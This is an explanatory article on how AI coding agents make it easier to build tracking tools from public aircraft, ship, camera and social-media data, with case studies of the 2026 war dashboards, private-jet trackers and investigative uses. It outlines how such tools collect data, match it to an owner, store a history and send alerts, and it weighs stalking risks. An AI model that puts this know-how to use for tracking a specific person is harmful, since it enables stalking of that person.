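# AI coding assistants and the building of personal tracking tools

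## Public location data and what coding agents change

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software from instructions in ordinary language, using tools such as a terminal and the web. People with little or no programming skill can use one to build working software. Some of what people build monitors the aircraft over a city, the ships near a port or the posts of a particular person. Reporters, hobbyists, governments and stalkers all have uses for such software. Much of the data it needs is public, and a request to build it can read the same whoever sends it, which makes it hard for an AI company to decide what its assistant should help with.

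Tracking software and most of the public feeds it runs on are much older than coding agents. The people who set up those feeds were mainly concerned with collisions and traffic jams.

### What aircraft and ships broadcast

Most aircraft broadcast their position by radio to every receiver in range, using a system called ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance-broadcast) that gets the position from satellite navigation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has required ADS-B in the busier parts of American airspace since January 2020. According to the FAA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the message is sent once per second and contains the aircraft's location, ground speed and a unique code, which for a US-registered plane corresponds to its tail number. The federal rule, in the eCFR's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements*,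 lists nineteen items that the message must contain and requires aircraft to keep transmitting every five seconds while stationary at an airport.

The case for the system is safety. Ground stations are much easier to place than radar, so controllers can now follow aircraft over large parts of Alaska that radar never covered, and a pilot with a receiver and a screen sees the same traffic as the controller. The system works only if any nearby aircraft or ground station can read the signal, and the standard specifies no encryption. An anonymous mode replaces the aircraft's code with a random temporary one, but only some small aircraft flying below 18,000 feet can use it, and pilots who use it give up air traffic control services.

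Members of the public can therefore listen too. *Icarus Flights*, the Global Investigative Journalism Network's account of a 2021 tutorial it hosted for reporters, says a ground receiver takes 10 to 20 minutes to set up. C4ADS, the nonprofit behind the flight-tracking tool in that tutorial, was giving receivers to volunteers for free because each one widens the tool's coverage.

Ships have an equivalent, AIS (the automatic identification system). Eriksson and Jeon's *How AIS works and what it does* traces it to a series of accidents at sea that showed the need for precise ship positions in crowded water and bad weather. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency, made AIS compulsory by the end of 2004 for all passenger ships, ships of 300 gross tonnage and upwards on international voyages, and cargo ships of 500 and upwards on domestic ones. The signal gives the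 ship's identity, type, position, course and speed. The RYA's *Automatic identification system (AIS)* tells British boat owners that small commercial vessels and cruising yachts don't have to carry it, so many private boats never appear in AIS data.

In December 2004, the month of the deadline, the IMO's safety committee condemned the publication of AIS data on the web as a danger to ships and ports, and urged governments to discourage anyone who supplied it. The IMO's *AIS transponders* still includes the condemnation, but ship positions are widely available on the web today.

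### Other open feeds, and data that is sold

Many cities publish pictures from their traffic cameras. The City of Austin, Texas, offers live images to anyone through its *Data & Performance Hub*. The links were once hard to find, so a local public radio journalist took them from the city's data portal and put them on a map, as Bernier recounts in *How To See What Austin Sees Through Its Traffic Cameras*. Each still picture refreshes once a minute.

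Satellite orbits are also public. The US military's Space Surveillance Network tracks objects in orbit by radar and telescope. CelesTrak's *A New Way to Obtain GP Data (aka TLEs)* (2020) gives their number as about 26,000. Sites such as CelesTrak publish the results, along with orbits that some satellite operators supply themselves. The live dashboards of 2026, such as WorldView, combine feeds like these on one screen.

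Social media posts differ from other feeds because people write them about themselves and each other. In March 2012 Apple stopped downloads of an app that told men where nearby women were spending their time. The app used only public information from social networks, according to Firstpost's *The newest way to stalk someone* (2012). A programmer who knew how to fetch the data built it without AI.

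Other location data is for sale, and it comes mainly from phones. *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, describes the two usual ways companies collect it. In one, an automatic auction decides which advertisement an app shows, and sends details about the user to dozens or hundreds of bidding firms in under a second. In the other, the app contains another company's tracking code, which sends data directly to that company. Either way, the record typically includes a device identifier and a time, and often a location. The US company Penlink sells Webloc to police, military and intelligence agencies. Webloc uses purchased records of this kind from up to 500 million devices.

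CalPrivacy's *California Data Broker Registry* defines a data broker as a business that collects people's personal information from various sources and sells it to other companies, even when those people never dealt with the business. Stanford HAI's *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that brokers commonly sell addresses and phone numbers, and that some offer more than 10,000 types of data to individuals, companies and governments. Only four US states regulate data brokers.

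Sold location data is easier for a state to control than open feeds because the state can give orders to the seller. Brokers registered in California have had to process deletion requests since August 1, 2026, and residents can send a request to all of them at once through a single state website. *California takes historic action against data brokers* (Office of the Governor of California, 2026) reports that more than 475,000 people had submitted requests by mid-August. A state has no similar way to delete the positions that aircraft broadcast by radio, because anyone who receives the signal can keep the data and nobody has a list of who did.

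The distinction between public data and broker data is not always clear. Penlink also sells Tangles, which searches social media and the open web, and Citizen Lab could not establish whether Tangles mixes in data from brokers.

### The four parts of a tracking tool

Any tracking tool has to collect data, match the records to one target, store a history and send an alert when something happens. Penlink's two products, Webloc and Tangles, together do all four. Webloc takes in a constantly updated stream of phone records, sorts them by device identifier and lets the customer look back up to three years. Tangles starts from a name, email address or phone number, finds the linked accounts and alerts the customer to new activity.

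A private person who wanted something similar used to need a programmer for every part, and collecting the data was usually the hardest. Much public data sits on web pages laid out for human readers, and a program that copies it (a "scraper") needs instructions for each site, which break when the site changes its layout. Bhardwaj, Diwan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond BeautifulSoup*, tested what a beginner could do across 35 websites, either by having a language model write the scraper or by giving an agent the whole job. With an agent, a single prompt and fewer than five corrections were often enough. Both agents they tested succeeded every time on simple pages. One of them ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is a very old model by late 2026, so the result is best read as a lower bound on what current agents can do.

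Matching location records is easy for aircraft and ships, which transmit their identity along with their position. It is harder for people, who use different names on different sites and may share a name with someone else. A coding agent can write the program that cleans the records and joins the tables, which is most of the work and the tedious part. Samsen Knowledge's *Coding agents as data analysis tools* summarises a three-hour workshop in 2026 where journalists and analysts with limited programming experience had agents do this with a database of San Francisco's trees. The agents decoded the neighbourhood codes and mapped about 200,000 records, at a total cost of $23 for all participants. Putting a tree in the wrong neighbourhood does little harm, but a false match in records about people makes the tool track the wrong person, and a user who cannot read the code is unlikely to notice.

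Storing a history takes the least skill. A small database and a program that runs on a timer are enough, and an agent can set up both. Yet this step turns a live map into a tracker. According to the city's page for Austin's *Traffic Cameras*, the cameras are for watching live conditions, and the city does not record or keep the video. A hobbyist whose program saved every still picture would have an archive that the city chose not to create.

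An alert automatically sends a message when a chosen event occurs, such as a text when a particular aircraft lands. A coding agent can write one very easily. Alerts save the user time, so a person who would never watch a screen for three weeks can leave a program to do it.

People often call this way of working vibe coding. The user describes what they want to an AI and does not write the code, or even read it closely. The Media Copilot, a newsletter for journalists, puts it this way in *Articles 2.0*: "Describe what you want, let the AI build it." In *104 posts tagged “vibe-coding”*, Simon Willison distinguishes vibe coding from AI-assisted programming in general, though with some overlap, and counts 244 vibe-coded tools of his own.

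It is hard to measure how much difference this makes to a beginner. In Reuters Institute's *I vibe coded a complex data visualisation and analysis dashboard*, one journalist describes spending a week on a tool for exploring a national health survey in the Philippines. Another account of the same project, from iMEdD Lab, says that you can build the pieces without knowing how to start, "but you need a lot of patience". According to DW Innovation, a journalist at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle who could already code turned to vibe coding because there was no time to write a wildfire-mapping tool by hand before the fire season. These are all success stories from people who chose to publish them, and people who give up mostly don't write about it. Still, the accounts suggest that an agent saves skilled people time and lets unskilled people make tools they otherwise could not, though with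 some days of frustration.

### How harmless facts add up

Aggregation means combining pieces of data that each reveal little but together reveal much more. In an invented example, a choir's website says that it rehearses in a church hall on Tuesdays at seven. Another singer posts a photograph of the choir and tags a woman called Dana. Dana has reviewed the café across the road and mentioned that she always eats there before singing. None of this is secret, but a stranger who combines it can work out where Dana is likely to be at half past six every Tuesday.

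Dana wrote only one of the three items. The choir and the other singer had no reason to think about her café, and none of the three could have seen the result by looking at their own page. Asking whether each item was public therefore helps little. Dana was protected mostly because somebody would have had to spend an evening finding the pieces, and then do the same for the next person. Software removes that work. If it also stores a history, a few weeks of dated posts would turn a guess about Tuesdays into a record of her routine, including the weeks when she stays at home.

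### Open-source intelligence, dual use and stalking

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is investigation that uses publicly available information; the term is unrelated to open-source software licences. According to GIJN, reporters have used it to expose the use of private jets to deport migrants from France and flights that carried illegally mined gold out of the Amazon. Penlink also markets Tangles as open-source intelligence, so you can infer from the label where the information came from, but very little about who is looking or why.

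A tool or an answer is dual-use when it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Bhardwaj and colleagues call easy scraping a "capability amplifier" for people such as researchers who detect fraud and spammers who evade controls. Nearly everything in a tracking tool is dual-use. For example, a database that stores the positions of wildfires could also store those of a former girlfriend.

Stalking is the most important harm here, but its legal definitions are hard to apply to requests for software. *What is stalking?*, from the US resource centre SPARC, describes a pattern of behaviour towards a specific person that would make a reasonable person afraid or cause them substantial emotional distress. Two incidents are generally enough. In England and Wales, the Crown Prosecution Service's *Stalking or Harassment* also sets a threshold of two or more occasions, and lists typical acts such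 as following someone, watching or spying on them, and monitoring their internet use. The US federal offence, section 2261A in govinfo's *Title 18*, adds a requirement of intent. It covers a person who uses an online service with intent to harass or intimidate someone, or to put them under surveillance for that purpose, through a course of conduct that causes serious fear or distress or would reasonably be expected to cause such distress.

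None of these definitions depends on whether the information was secret. A stalker can break the law using only lawfully public data, because the crime is defined by the pattern of behaviour and its purpose. Each act may look harmless on its own. SPARC gives the example of a bouquet of roses, which becomes terrifying when it comes from an abusive ex-boyfriend who was not supposed to know the recipient's new address. The US Department of Justice says stalking is hard to police because officers respond to individual incidents, while the offence is a pattern. An assistant may be even less able to recognise the pattern, since it might see only one request for a program that then repeats the tracking by itself.

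The Office of Justice Programs' *Stalking* reports that about 3.4 million Americans aged 16 or over were stalked in 2019, and that most victims knew the person responsible. A former partner already knows the victim's name, car, friends and place of work, so the hard part of matching location data to a person is done before any software is built. Prosecutions of stalkers who used AI tools offer some evidence of how much the software adds.

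### Places, vehicles and people

It seems natural to worry more about tools that track vehicles than about tools that monitor places, and to worry most about tools that track people. Deutsche Welle's fire map monitors places, an ADS-B receiver tracks vehicles, and the app that Apple pulled in 2012 tracked people. A rule based on this distinction would be easy to state, and an assistant could often apply it from the request alone, without guessing at anyone's motives.

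A tool for tracking vehicles or places can easily be used to track people. The C4ADS tool lets a reporter search for a single aircraft or for every aircraft that crossed an area in a given period, and registration records can then identify an aircraft's owner. The position of a private jet that mostly carries one family reveals a good deal about that family, while a container ship's position reveals almost nothing about any individual crew member. Similarly, a camera pointed at a motorway junction and one pointed at somebody's front door both monitor a place, but the second also monitors the people who live there.

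## WorldView and the live dashboards of 2026

WorldView is a 3D globe that runs in a web browser and displays several public feeds. It shows thousands of aircraft and the streets of whole cities, but almost nothing about any particular person. Bilawal Sidhu, a former product manager on Google Maps, built it over a weekend in February 2026. In YesPress' *Bilawal Sidhu*, he describes it as what you would get if Google Earth and Palantir had a baby. Palantir is a US company that sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies.

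Sidhu used voice notes and screenshots to tell up to eight coding agents at once what he wanted. The agents ran on Google's Gemini 3.1, Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3, which newer models have since overtaken. Screenshots suit this kind of project because many of its faults are visible, such as planes that are too big or a label that covers half of Texas. But a screenshot doesn't show that an aircraft's position is ten minutes old, so someone who understands the feed has to catch that.

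### Live data and scenery

WorldView's globe showed the live positions of more than 7,000 aircraft, using their ADS-B signals. It also showed more than 180 satellites, whose current positions the program calculated from their published orbits. This method works well for a few days at a time, unless a satellite's operator uses its engines to move it.

The traffic camera pictures were also real, and came from Austin, Texas. They showed whether a junction was busy, but at one picture a minute, a car doing 60 miles an hour travels a mile between pictures, so it would be hard to follow from one junction to the next.

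The planes on the display were real, but much of the rest was not live. The 3D city models come from photographs, so they show buildings as they stood when photographed. The program simulated traffic on real roads, so none of the dots moving along them corresponded to an actual car.

Sidhu later published the code, and OSS Insight's *bilawalsidhu/gods-eye-view* gives its description as "A spy satellite simulator in your browser, except the data is real." The plane and orbit data are real, but no satellite sends pictures to WorldView. The browser draws the view from above using the city models, and the spy-satellite look is a visual effect. Sidhu openly pitches the tool partly to people who want to feel as though they have their own spy satellite. A stranger who sees a screenshot without this explanation could easily mistake the simulated traffic for surveillance of real drivers.

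A tracking tool has four parts: collecting data, matching it to a target, storing a history and sending alerts. The February version mostly collected data. Matching took no extra work for aircraft, but none of the layers included phone records, social media accounts or facial recognition. A user could follow a plane and perhaps guess who was on it, but could not track the passengers once they left the airport.

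### Replaying the strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on Saturday, February 28, about a week after Sidhu built WorldView. In *Ex-Google PM Builds God's Eye to Monitor Iran in 4D*, Sidhu (2026) says he was watching the news when he realised that he already had the infrastructure to monitor the attack. He set a group of AI agents to save every open signal they could find before the sources cleared their temporary copies. The saved signals added time, the fourth dimension in the title, so a viewer can drag a timeline and replay the day on the globe.

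The replay starts with a spike in GPS jamming, the use of radio noise to drown out satellite navigation. The jamming is inferred from aircraft's ADS-B messages, which include how accurate their position is. A program can colour an area red when many planes there report poor accuracy. Airliners then begin to turn away, although a Turkish Airlines flight and a Virgin Atlantic flight carry on. Iran closes its airspace after the first strike, and Iraq follows. Kuwait and other Gulf states close theirs as Iran retaliates against American bases, and planes circle while their crews work out where they can land. Later, the tankers leave the Strait of Hormuz.

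This is a good account of how civilian traffic reacted to a war, and it would have been very tedious to assemble by hand, but it is a weaker account of the war itself. None of the feeds that Sidhu lists can detect an explosion, so the strikes on the map must have come from people's reports. Military aircraft can turn off their transmitters to avoid being tracked. The ship data also has gaps, because free AIS feeds depend largely on receivers along the coast, and coverage further out usually costs money. The jamming shown in red on the map also interfered with the navigation signals that planes use to work out the positions they broadcast, so the aircraft layer was least reliable in the areas of most interest to viewers.

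Sidhu's most original claim is that American, Russian, Chinese and European satellites passed over Iran around the time of the strikes, and that events on the map tended to happen when a satellite was overhead. He guesses that the early passes recorded the targets and the later ones photographed the damage. He also says some spy satellites are missing from the data or appear only at their last known position.

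I would expect the same pattern on a quiet day.

 

The satellites that take these pictures circle the Earth about fifteen times a day on paths their operators can't change much at short notice. Suppose a hundred of them each pass within view of Iran twice a day. That makes 200 passes, or one roughly every seven minutes, so any event would have a satellite close by. A published orbit also doesn't show where the camera is pointing. Sidhu's guess may well be right, since governments do want pictures of what they have bombed, but the lines on the globe aren't evidence for it.

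### Access and capability

Sidhu argues that only the access is new. Governments have long been able to put planes, ships and satellites on one map, and now one person can do it at home. Some people who shared WorldView went further and declared Palantir finished. A Palantir co-founder replied that the company's edge is in secure, large-scale defence systems that work with classified data. Sidhu agreed and said he could only dream of having such data, but he still found it remarkable how complete a picture public sources gave.

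The co-founder has the stronger argument in this exchange. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform powered by Palantir, helped the attackers strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By the end of a month the total was 13,000. WorldView, by contrast, could replay the routes airliners took during that time. The two look similar, and Sidhu says founders of defence companies told him that his visuals were far ahead of what the US military buys, though they had some reason to praise his work because they wanted to work with him.

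The claim about access also needs qualifying, because the one person at home was Sidhu, who has himself pointed out that the three days of building came after six years at Google. According to YesPress, he shipped a mapping tool for developers there that covers more than 100 countries. He knew which feeds existed, how to pin them to a globe and what a working result should look like. The same eight agents would have written code just as fast for a beginner, who would have known much less about what to ask for.

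Publishing the code changed this. OSS Insight counted 1,901 forks, copies that other people can alter. Many people fork a project and never touch it again, so the number of working offshoots is surely much smaller. P2P Foundation's *Gaia Earth View* describes one. Michael Haupt, who disliked the suggestion of surveillance from above, added seven ecological layers to the existing globe, including soil moisture, deforestation alerts and vegetation health.

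So the access argument is stronger for the people who came after Sidhu than for Sidhu, because they can start from an expert's finished work and ask an agent to add one more layer. Somebody with worse intentions than Haupt could do the same, but they would still have to find data about their target and match it correctly, and the published globe helps very little with either.

### The war dashboards

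WorldView was one of many live dashboards. Forster (2026), in *'God's view'*, reports that World Monitor, another free dashboard, had 4.4 million visits between January and the middle of March. Its creator, Elie Habib, runs the music streaming company Anghami and is a trained engineer. Habib vibe-coded the site in a weekend and thinks that writing it by hand would have taken at least a year. This is a guess, but even if it is several times too high, he saved a lot of time. In the profile *World Monitor* (2026), Habib says that existing tools of this kind cost governments and big companies tens of thousands of dollars a year.

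World Monitor draws on more than 450 sources, which vary widely in speed and reliability. Its website lists live military flights, databases of armed clashes and protests, Israeli rocket alerts with 1,480 Hebrew-to-English siren translations, and 26 Telegram channels.

It merges ship signals with published reports on the US fleet, which helps because warships often don't transmit. A rocket alert is official and seconds old, a fleet report may be days old, and a Telegram post might be of any age or reliability. Each is useful if the user knows what it is, but when they all appear on one globe, the user has to remember which is which.

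The site promises that people who spot unusual flights or naval movements early will have a decisive advantage over those who wait for the morning briefing. Habib was more modest when speaking to Forster, saying that the next step was to separate the signals from the noise, because otherwise there was too much noise.

Other dashboards tracked more than places and vehicles. Monitor the Situation, whose co-creator works for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, shows the locations of world leaders and internet outages, among other things. This puts named people on the map, although world leaders are a special case because reporters follow them as part of their job. At one point on a Friday in March, more than 3,200 people were watching the dashboard.

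The critics' complaints fall into two groups, and the first is about accuracy. Many dashboards use an AI model to choose headlines or explain how events are connected. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Forster that "the hallucination risk is real" when a model has to judge what matters or what caused what. While a faulty feed might leave a ship off the map, a model can invent a reason for the ship's movements that reads as smoothly as a true one.

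The other complaint is that accurate data may not help. Craig Silverman, who writes about digital deception for Indicator, collected and tested 38 of these dashboards, with Claude Code running a parallel analysis. Silverman (2026), in *I analyzed 38 "situation monitoring" dashboards*, concludes that many simply give users the illusion of being a high-end trader or analyst with the information needed to make decisions. But Silverman also picks out some that journalists and researchers can use, along with open-source ones they can adapt.

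McBrien (2026) is harsher in *Situational Unawareness*, arguing that most users get a chaotic screen from which no sane person could draw a conclusion, and that the result is an intense form of doomscrolling. Vibe coding makes this worse because it produces dashboards that look professional, and people tend to believe things that look good. Until recently, a polished interface was at least weak evidence that somebody had spent time and money on a product, but an agent can now build one in an afternoon, whether or not anyone has checked the data.

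McBrien's best example is the Pentagon Pizza Report, an account that tracks how busy pizzerias near the Pentagon are. At 2:04 one morning in January, during the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, it posted that a nearby pizzeria was suddenly busy. The people behind the account took this as proof that their method works. But one hit is weak evidence without knowing how often the pizzeria gets busy on ordinary nights. If it had a surprising rush one night in twenty, and there were two secret raids a year, the account would post about 18 alerts a year, and about 16 of them would be false alarms even if the method caught both raids.

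The same problem affects the jamming at the start of Sidhu's replay, which he found when he already knew the hour of the attack. To use jamming as a warning, he would have to know how often it rises in that region without bombs following, and he can't learn that from a replay of a single day.

McBrien concludes that no amount of public data will let you predict the future, which seems too strong. One of the essay's own examples shows public data working well, at least for describing the present. When Hurricane Beryl cut the power to 2.2 million people in 2024, a Texan used the map of closed restaurants in the burger chain Whataburger's app to see where the outages were. This worked because the link had an obvious explanation (a restaurant without power can't cook) and anyone nearby could check it by looking out of the window. The pizza theory also has a plausible explanation, but there is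 no easy way to check it.

Adding more layers doesn't solve this by itself. Indicator's guide to weighing digital evidence warns against collecting too much and analysing it too little, and says one strong indicator is rarely enough to support a conclusion. Multiple indicators also have to be independent, and those on a crowded dashboard may not be. WorldView's jamming and aircraft layers both come from ADS-B, so when they agree, it is partly because they use the same data. Likewise, five headlines that repeat one Telegram post are one piece of evidence.

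For most users a mistake wastes an evening, but people who bet can lose money. Some dashboards show live odds from prediction markets, where users have wagered on questions such as whether Iran's supreme leader would be ousted, and a gambler gains by acting before a report is confirmed. McBrien found that the Pentagon Pizza Index, a similar project, had a warning at the bottom of the page not to base financial decisions on pizza. A banner and a button inviting visitors to bet on geopolitics partly hid the warning.

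People who are wrongly accused suffer the most harm. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, amateurs on public forums searched photographs and videos for the culprit and named one wrong suspect after another, most of them people of colour. Abuse followed each time. They did this without coding agents. The war dashboards don't name suspects, which limits the harm they can do, but they rely on much the same habit of finding patterns in a mass of public material.

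### Tools that reporters build for themselves

Sidhu and Habib both had technical backgrounds, so their weekend projects are poor evidence of what a beginner can do. A second guide by Indicator, on vibe coding for open-source investigators, provides better evidence. It draws on interviews with five people in journalism and OSINT who have built their own tools. None is a software engineer, and two say they have no technical background.

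Eitan Livne, who runs a company that trains investigators, had spent twenty years collecting texts in regional forms of Arabic and had once hoped to build a start-up around them. Livne loaded the examples into Base44, a vibe-coding app, and described what the tool should do. Within days, Livne had a working program that identifies a text's dialect. Livne says Moroccan and Iraqi Arabic differ more than English and German do. A dialect can give investigators a hint about where an anonymous writer comes from, but it doesn't identify the writer.

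Livne could not have written the program but had the texts, which were the rare part, and knew the subject well enough to notice if the tool called a Moroccan text Iraqi. Livne is more like Sidhu than like the typical user of a war dashboard, because in both cases the agent did the programming and the person supplied years of knowledge about the subject, including enough to spot a wrong answer.

Henk van Ess, who trains newsrooms to use AI and has released tools to the public, sums up the method as "If you can describe it, you can make it." That is true of getting a tool to run, but the journalist who built the Philippine health dashboard told Reuters Institute that publication still needed an editor's sharp eye and a bit of software engineering.

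Many reporters avoid that problem by never publishing their tools. Omer Benjakob, an investigative reporter at the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, has built more than a dozen that stay on one laptop. In Indicator's view, most investigators will get more from private tools than from public ones, which bring risks and raise expectations. A private tool only has to work for one person on one kind of task, and its owner can check each result against the original source before publishing anything.

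It also means that outsiders see only a fraction of what people build. Silverman could review 38 dashboards because their makers put them on the web and wanted visitors. Nobody can review the tools on Benjakob's laptop without an invitation, and the same would be true of a tool a stalker built. In either case, the AI company whose model wrote the code may be the only other party with a record of what the user asked for.

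## Trackers for private jets and ships

Tracking a private jet can amount to tracking the family that owns it. People were building jet trackers years before coding agents existed, and the jets' owners were already objecting.

### From a radio code to a name

The code an aircraft broadcasts corresponds to its registration number, and the FAA's public registry links that number to an owner. If the owner is an individual, the entry can include their name and postal address. Looking this up takes very little skill. In 2026 one developer published a connector that lets AI assistants query US registrations, with a setting that hides the owners' details.

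The search for a plane's owner often ends at a company. *U.S. Aircraft LLCs Get Relief From Federal Reporting Requirements* (Daleo, 2026) describes limited liability companies as a common structure for owning and leasing aircraft. Owners have ordinary reasons for this, such as sharing a plane with partners, but it can leave the registry showing a company name that nobody recognizes. *Treasury Ends Reporting Requirement For U.S. Aircraft LLCs* (Ryan, 2026) explains that American companies also no longer have to tell the US Treasury who really owns them, under a rule made final in August 2026. Government investigators therefore have one less way to find out who is behind a plane, but hobbyists are unaffected because those filings were never public.

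The registry tends to give rich aircraft owners more privacy than other owners. A billionaire's jet normally belongs to a company that lawyers set up, while someone who flies a small Cessna at weekends may well have registered it in their own name at their home address.

Even when a tracker identifies a jet's owner correctly, the owner may not be on board. Owners lend their jets to relatives and charter them to strangers, and crews fly them empty to collect the next passenger. AOPA's *Implementation of Section 803 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024* (2026), a letter to the FAA from four aviation groups, says that members' aircraft carry government officials, medical patients and relief workers. The groups offer this as a reason to hide owners' names, but it is also a reason to doubt that an owner's name identifies the passengers.

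How much it matters that the owner may not be aboard depends on who is using the tracker. Suppose a jet makes ten flights in a month and the owner is on six of them. A reporter who relied on the flight alone to write that the owner attended a meeting would be wrong four times in ten, which is far too often to publish. A stalker who waited at the airport each time would still find the owner six times, so the uncertainty that makes jet tracking poor evidence does much less to make it safe.

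### Jack Sweeney's accounts

In June 2020 Jack Sweeney, a Florida teenager, set up a Twitter account called ElonJet that posted whenever Elon Musk's jet took off or landed. Sweeney wrote the program without a coding agent. It checked ADS-B signals from volunteers' receivers, worked out which airport the plane had used and posted the result with a map. Later posts estimated the fuel burned and the carbon emitted. The program could easily be adapted to follow other jets, and Sweeney soon ran more than a dozen accounts, including one for Russian oligarchs' jets after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

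In late 2021, Musk privately told Sweeney that the ElonJet account was a security risk and offered him $5,000 to take it down. Sweeney asked for $50,000, and they made no deal. After buying Twitter in October 2022, Musk promised to leave the account up as a matter of free speech, then suspended it in December. He said a stalker had followed a car carrying one of Musk's children in Los Angeles, and threatened to sue Sweeney. The Washington Post later reported that the incident happened at a petrol station 26 miles from the airport, 23 hours after ElonJet had last located the jet. Police told the paper they had not yet found a link to the account.

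Twitter also banned posts that revealed a person's live location, and suspended several journalists who had covered the dispute. Sweeney returned with an account that reported the jet's movements a day late, which the new rule allowed.

Taylor Swift's lawyers wrote to Sweeney in December 2023, accusing him of stalking and harassment and saying his posts gave people who wanted to hurt Swift a map for doing it. Swift had much more reason to be afraid than most people, since police had arrested several men for turning up at her homes. Sweeney replied that the information was public and that anyone with a jet should expect people to track it. Swift's spokesperson said the timing of stalkers' visits suggested a connection with the posts, but published no proof. In October 2024 Meta suspended Sweeney's jet accounts on Instagram, Facebook and Threads, citing the risk of physical harm.

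Sweeney's point that the data was already public is the weaker part of his case, because few of ElonJet's half a million followers would have looked up the plane themselves, and the account did it for them. An airport and a landing time are enough for someone who wants to follow a car from the airport, even though the posts never named a house.

Accountability is a better argument. In *How to Track Private Jets With Public Data*, the activist blog Resistance Kitty (2026) complains that the rich tell everyone else to cut back while flying to Davos in jets that burn more fuel in an hour than the reader burns in a year. The fuel comparison is roughly right for a large jet, which burns about 450 gallons an hour, and an average American driver, who burns about that much in a year. Voters and shareholders might reasonably want to know about such flights, and which politicians fly on whose plane.

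Critics of private aviation hardly ever need live data. A jet's total emissions for a year are the same if every flight appears a day late, and so is a list of its trips to Davos. A delay would have left Sweeney's trackers almost as useful to these critics, while making it much harder for anyone to meet the plane. But it would not hide a routine. If a jet lands at the same small airport every Friday evening, a month of late posts is enough to predict the next Friday's landing.

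### ShadowBroker

ShadowBroker, a free dashboard, appeared in March 2026. Its developer, vancecookcobxin, describes in *I built a real-time OSINT dashboard pulling 15 live global feeds* being tired of switching between flight trackers, ship trackers and Twitter whenever something happened in the world. The program runs on the user's computer and puts this information on one map, which includes more than 25,000 ships. It resembles the war dashboards of the same month in most respects.

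The Shadowbroker dashboard stands out for its layer of private jets labelled by owner. The feature list in *Shadowbroker_WinPort* (Monolithcreative), a copy for Windows, shows this layer on by default and puts tracking billionaires' jets first among the suggested uses. The layer for yachts and other small civilian vessels is off by default. In a later post, *My OSINT dashboard with 60 feeds now has a pseudonymous P2P testnet*, vancecookcobxin (2026) recalls having "had a blast" following billionaires' jets and yachts.

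The labels matter because matching a jet to its owner is the hard part, and somebody only has to do it once. Every copy of the program can then reuse the match, even for users who could never have worked it out themselves. Mistakes spread the same way. If the owner sells the jet, any copy with an old list will keep showing the seller's name on it.

ShadowBroker is also closer than WorldView to being a complete tracker. It draws a trail behind each aircraft, although in March the author still described a proper archive of past flights as something to add later. By May, the project's page (BigBodyCobain, 2026, *Shadowbroker*) offered a way to connect an AI agent that can read every layer and deliver alerts, so a user could ask in a sentence for roughly what Sweeney had to program.

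According to the same page, the project "does not introduce new surveillance capabilities" because all its data is already public. This is correct for any single feed, but a map that keeps trails, names owners and sends alerts can do things that a raw list of aircraft codes can't.

It is unclear how much of ShadowBroker an AI wrote. The launch post says "I wrote a dashboard" and does not mention AI. It describes the engineering in some detail, including how 30,000 moving objects crashed the map until the author cut the data sent to the browser by about 90%. The May post recommends AI agents for analysing the data but does not say that one wrote the code.

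Readers of the launch post on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, suspected almost at once that AI had been used. One noticed a crooked text diagram of the kind Claude tends to produce. Others couldn't get the program to run on a Mac, and one found that the first release included the author's private settings files. If a news item contained a word such as "missile", the program picked a random number between 75 and 95 and displayed it as the percentage chance of escalation within 24 hours. Another commenter found that the drones on the map were simulated.

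All this could mean that an agent wrote the program and nobody read it closely, but a human in a hurry can also leave placeholders in. An AI probably wrote much of the code under the direction of someone who understood the result fairly well, though the posts and the repository don't contain enough information to estimate its share. The fake percentage is a bigger problem than who wrote it, because a user who trusts the program would believe that somebody had calculated the risk.

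ShadowBroker probably adds little danger for famous people, whose jets were already easy to follow in 2020 and who can afford guards. Easily built tracking software is a greater threat to private pilots whom hobbyists have never listed. A stalker who already knows which plane an ex-partner flies doesn't need the owner labels, and an agent could write a tracker for that one plane without any of ShadowBroker's other feeds.

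### The same feeds in investigations

Sweeney's program reported where a given plane went. Bellingcat, a Dutch non-profit that investigates using public sources, has built a tool that can search for planes by the places they have been. *Eye on the sky* (Williams, 2025) gives the example of searching for aircraft that have been in both Moscow and New York within 24 hours. This helps investigators discover who kept travelling to Russia, because they don't have to suspect a particular jet beforehand.

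Williams's other example is how many helicopters normally patrol a certain border, which is the kind of baseline that the war dashboards lacked.

Investigators were tracking planes for political reasons long before 2026. Emmanuel Freudenthal, a freelance journalist who helped GIJN update its flight-tracking guide, runs Dictator Alert, which follows the aircraft of authoritarian governments. It is technically much the same as ElonJet, but the two differ in whom they follow and why, which can't be seen in the code.

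Deportation flights show why live data sometimes matters. In March 2025 a federal judge told the US government to turn round any planes taking Venezuelan migrants to El Salvador. Reporters used flight data to establish that two planes were already in the air when the judge spoke, and that they carried on. If a rule had delayed all tracking by a day, the public would not have learned this until after the next morning's papers were out.

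Most monitoring of deportation flights is slow and tedious. Tom Cartwright, a retired banker, spent years logging them for the group Witness at the Border, before Human Rights First took over the work in 2025. The registry is of limited help because the government charters planes from private airlines that also fly ordinary customers, so trackers have to recognise a deportation flight from its route. They are following a government programme and don't need to know the names of the people on board.

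Trackers of Russia's "shadow fleet" do similar work at sea. After Western governments capped the price of Russian oil in December 2022, Russia began shipping much of its crude on tankers that were mostly old, with obscure owners and doubtful insurance. A tanker can change its name and flag, but it keeps the same IMO number for life, so trackers can still link it to its earlier records.

Some of these crews switch off their AIS transmitter or make it broadcast a false position, so companies such as TankerTrackers compare the signals with satellite photographs. If a photograph shows a tanker at a Russian oil terminal while its signal places it hundreds of miles away, the crew has almost certainly faked the position. A missing signal is weaker evidence of deception, because free feeds also lose ships that are transmitting normally far from the coast.

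When a jet is registered to an anonymous shell company, it is usually impossible to find out who is on board. But for someone tracking the shadow fleet, a tanker that passes through three unknown companies in two years is a reason to look harder, even if the real owner is never identified. Single-ship companies are also normal in legitimate shipping, so ownership records alone can't prove that a tanker belongs to the shadow fleet.

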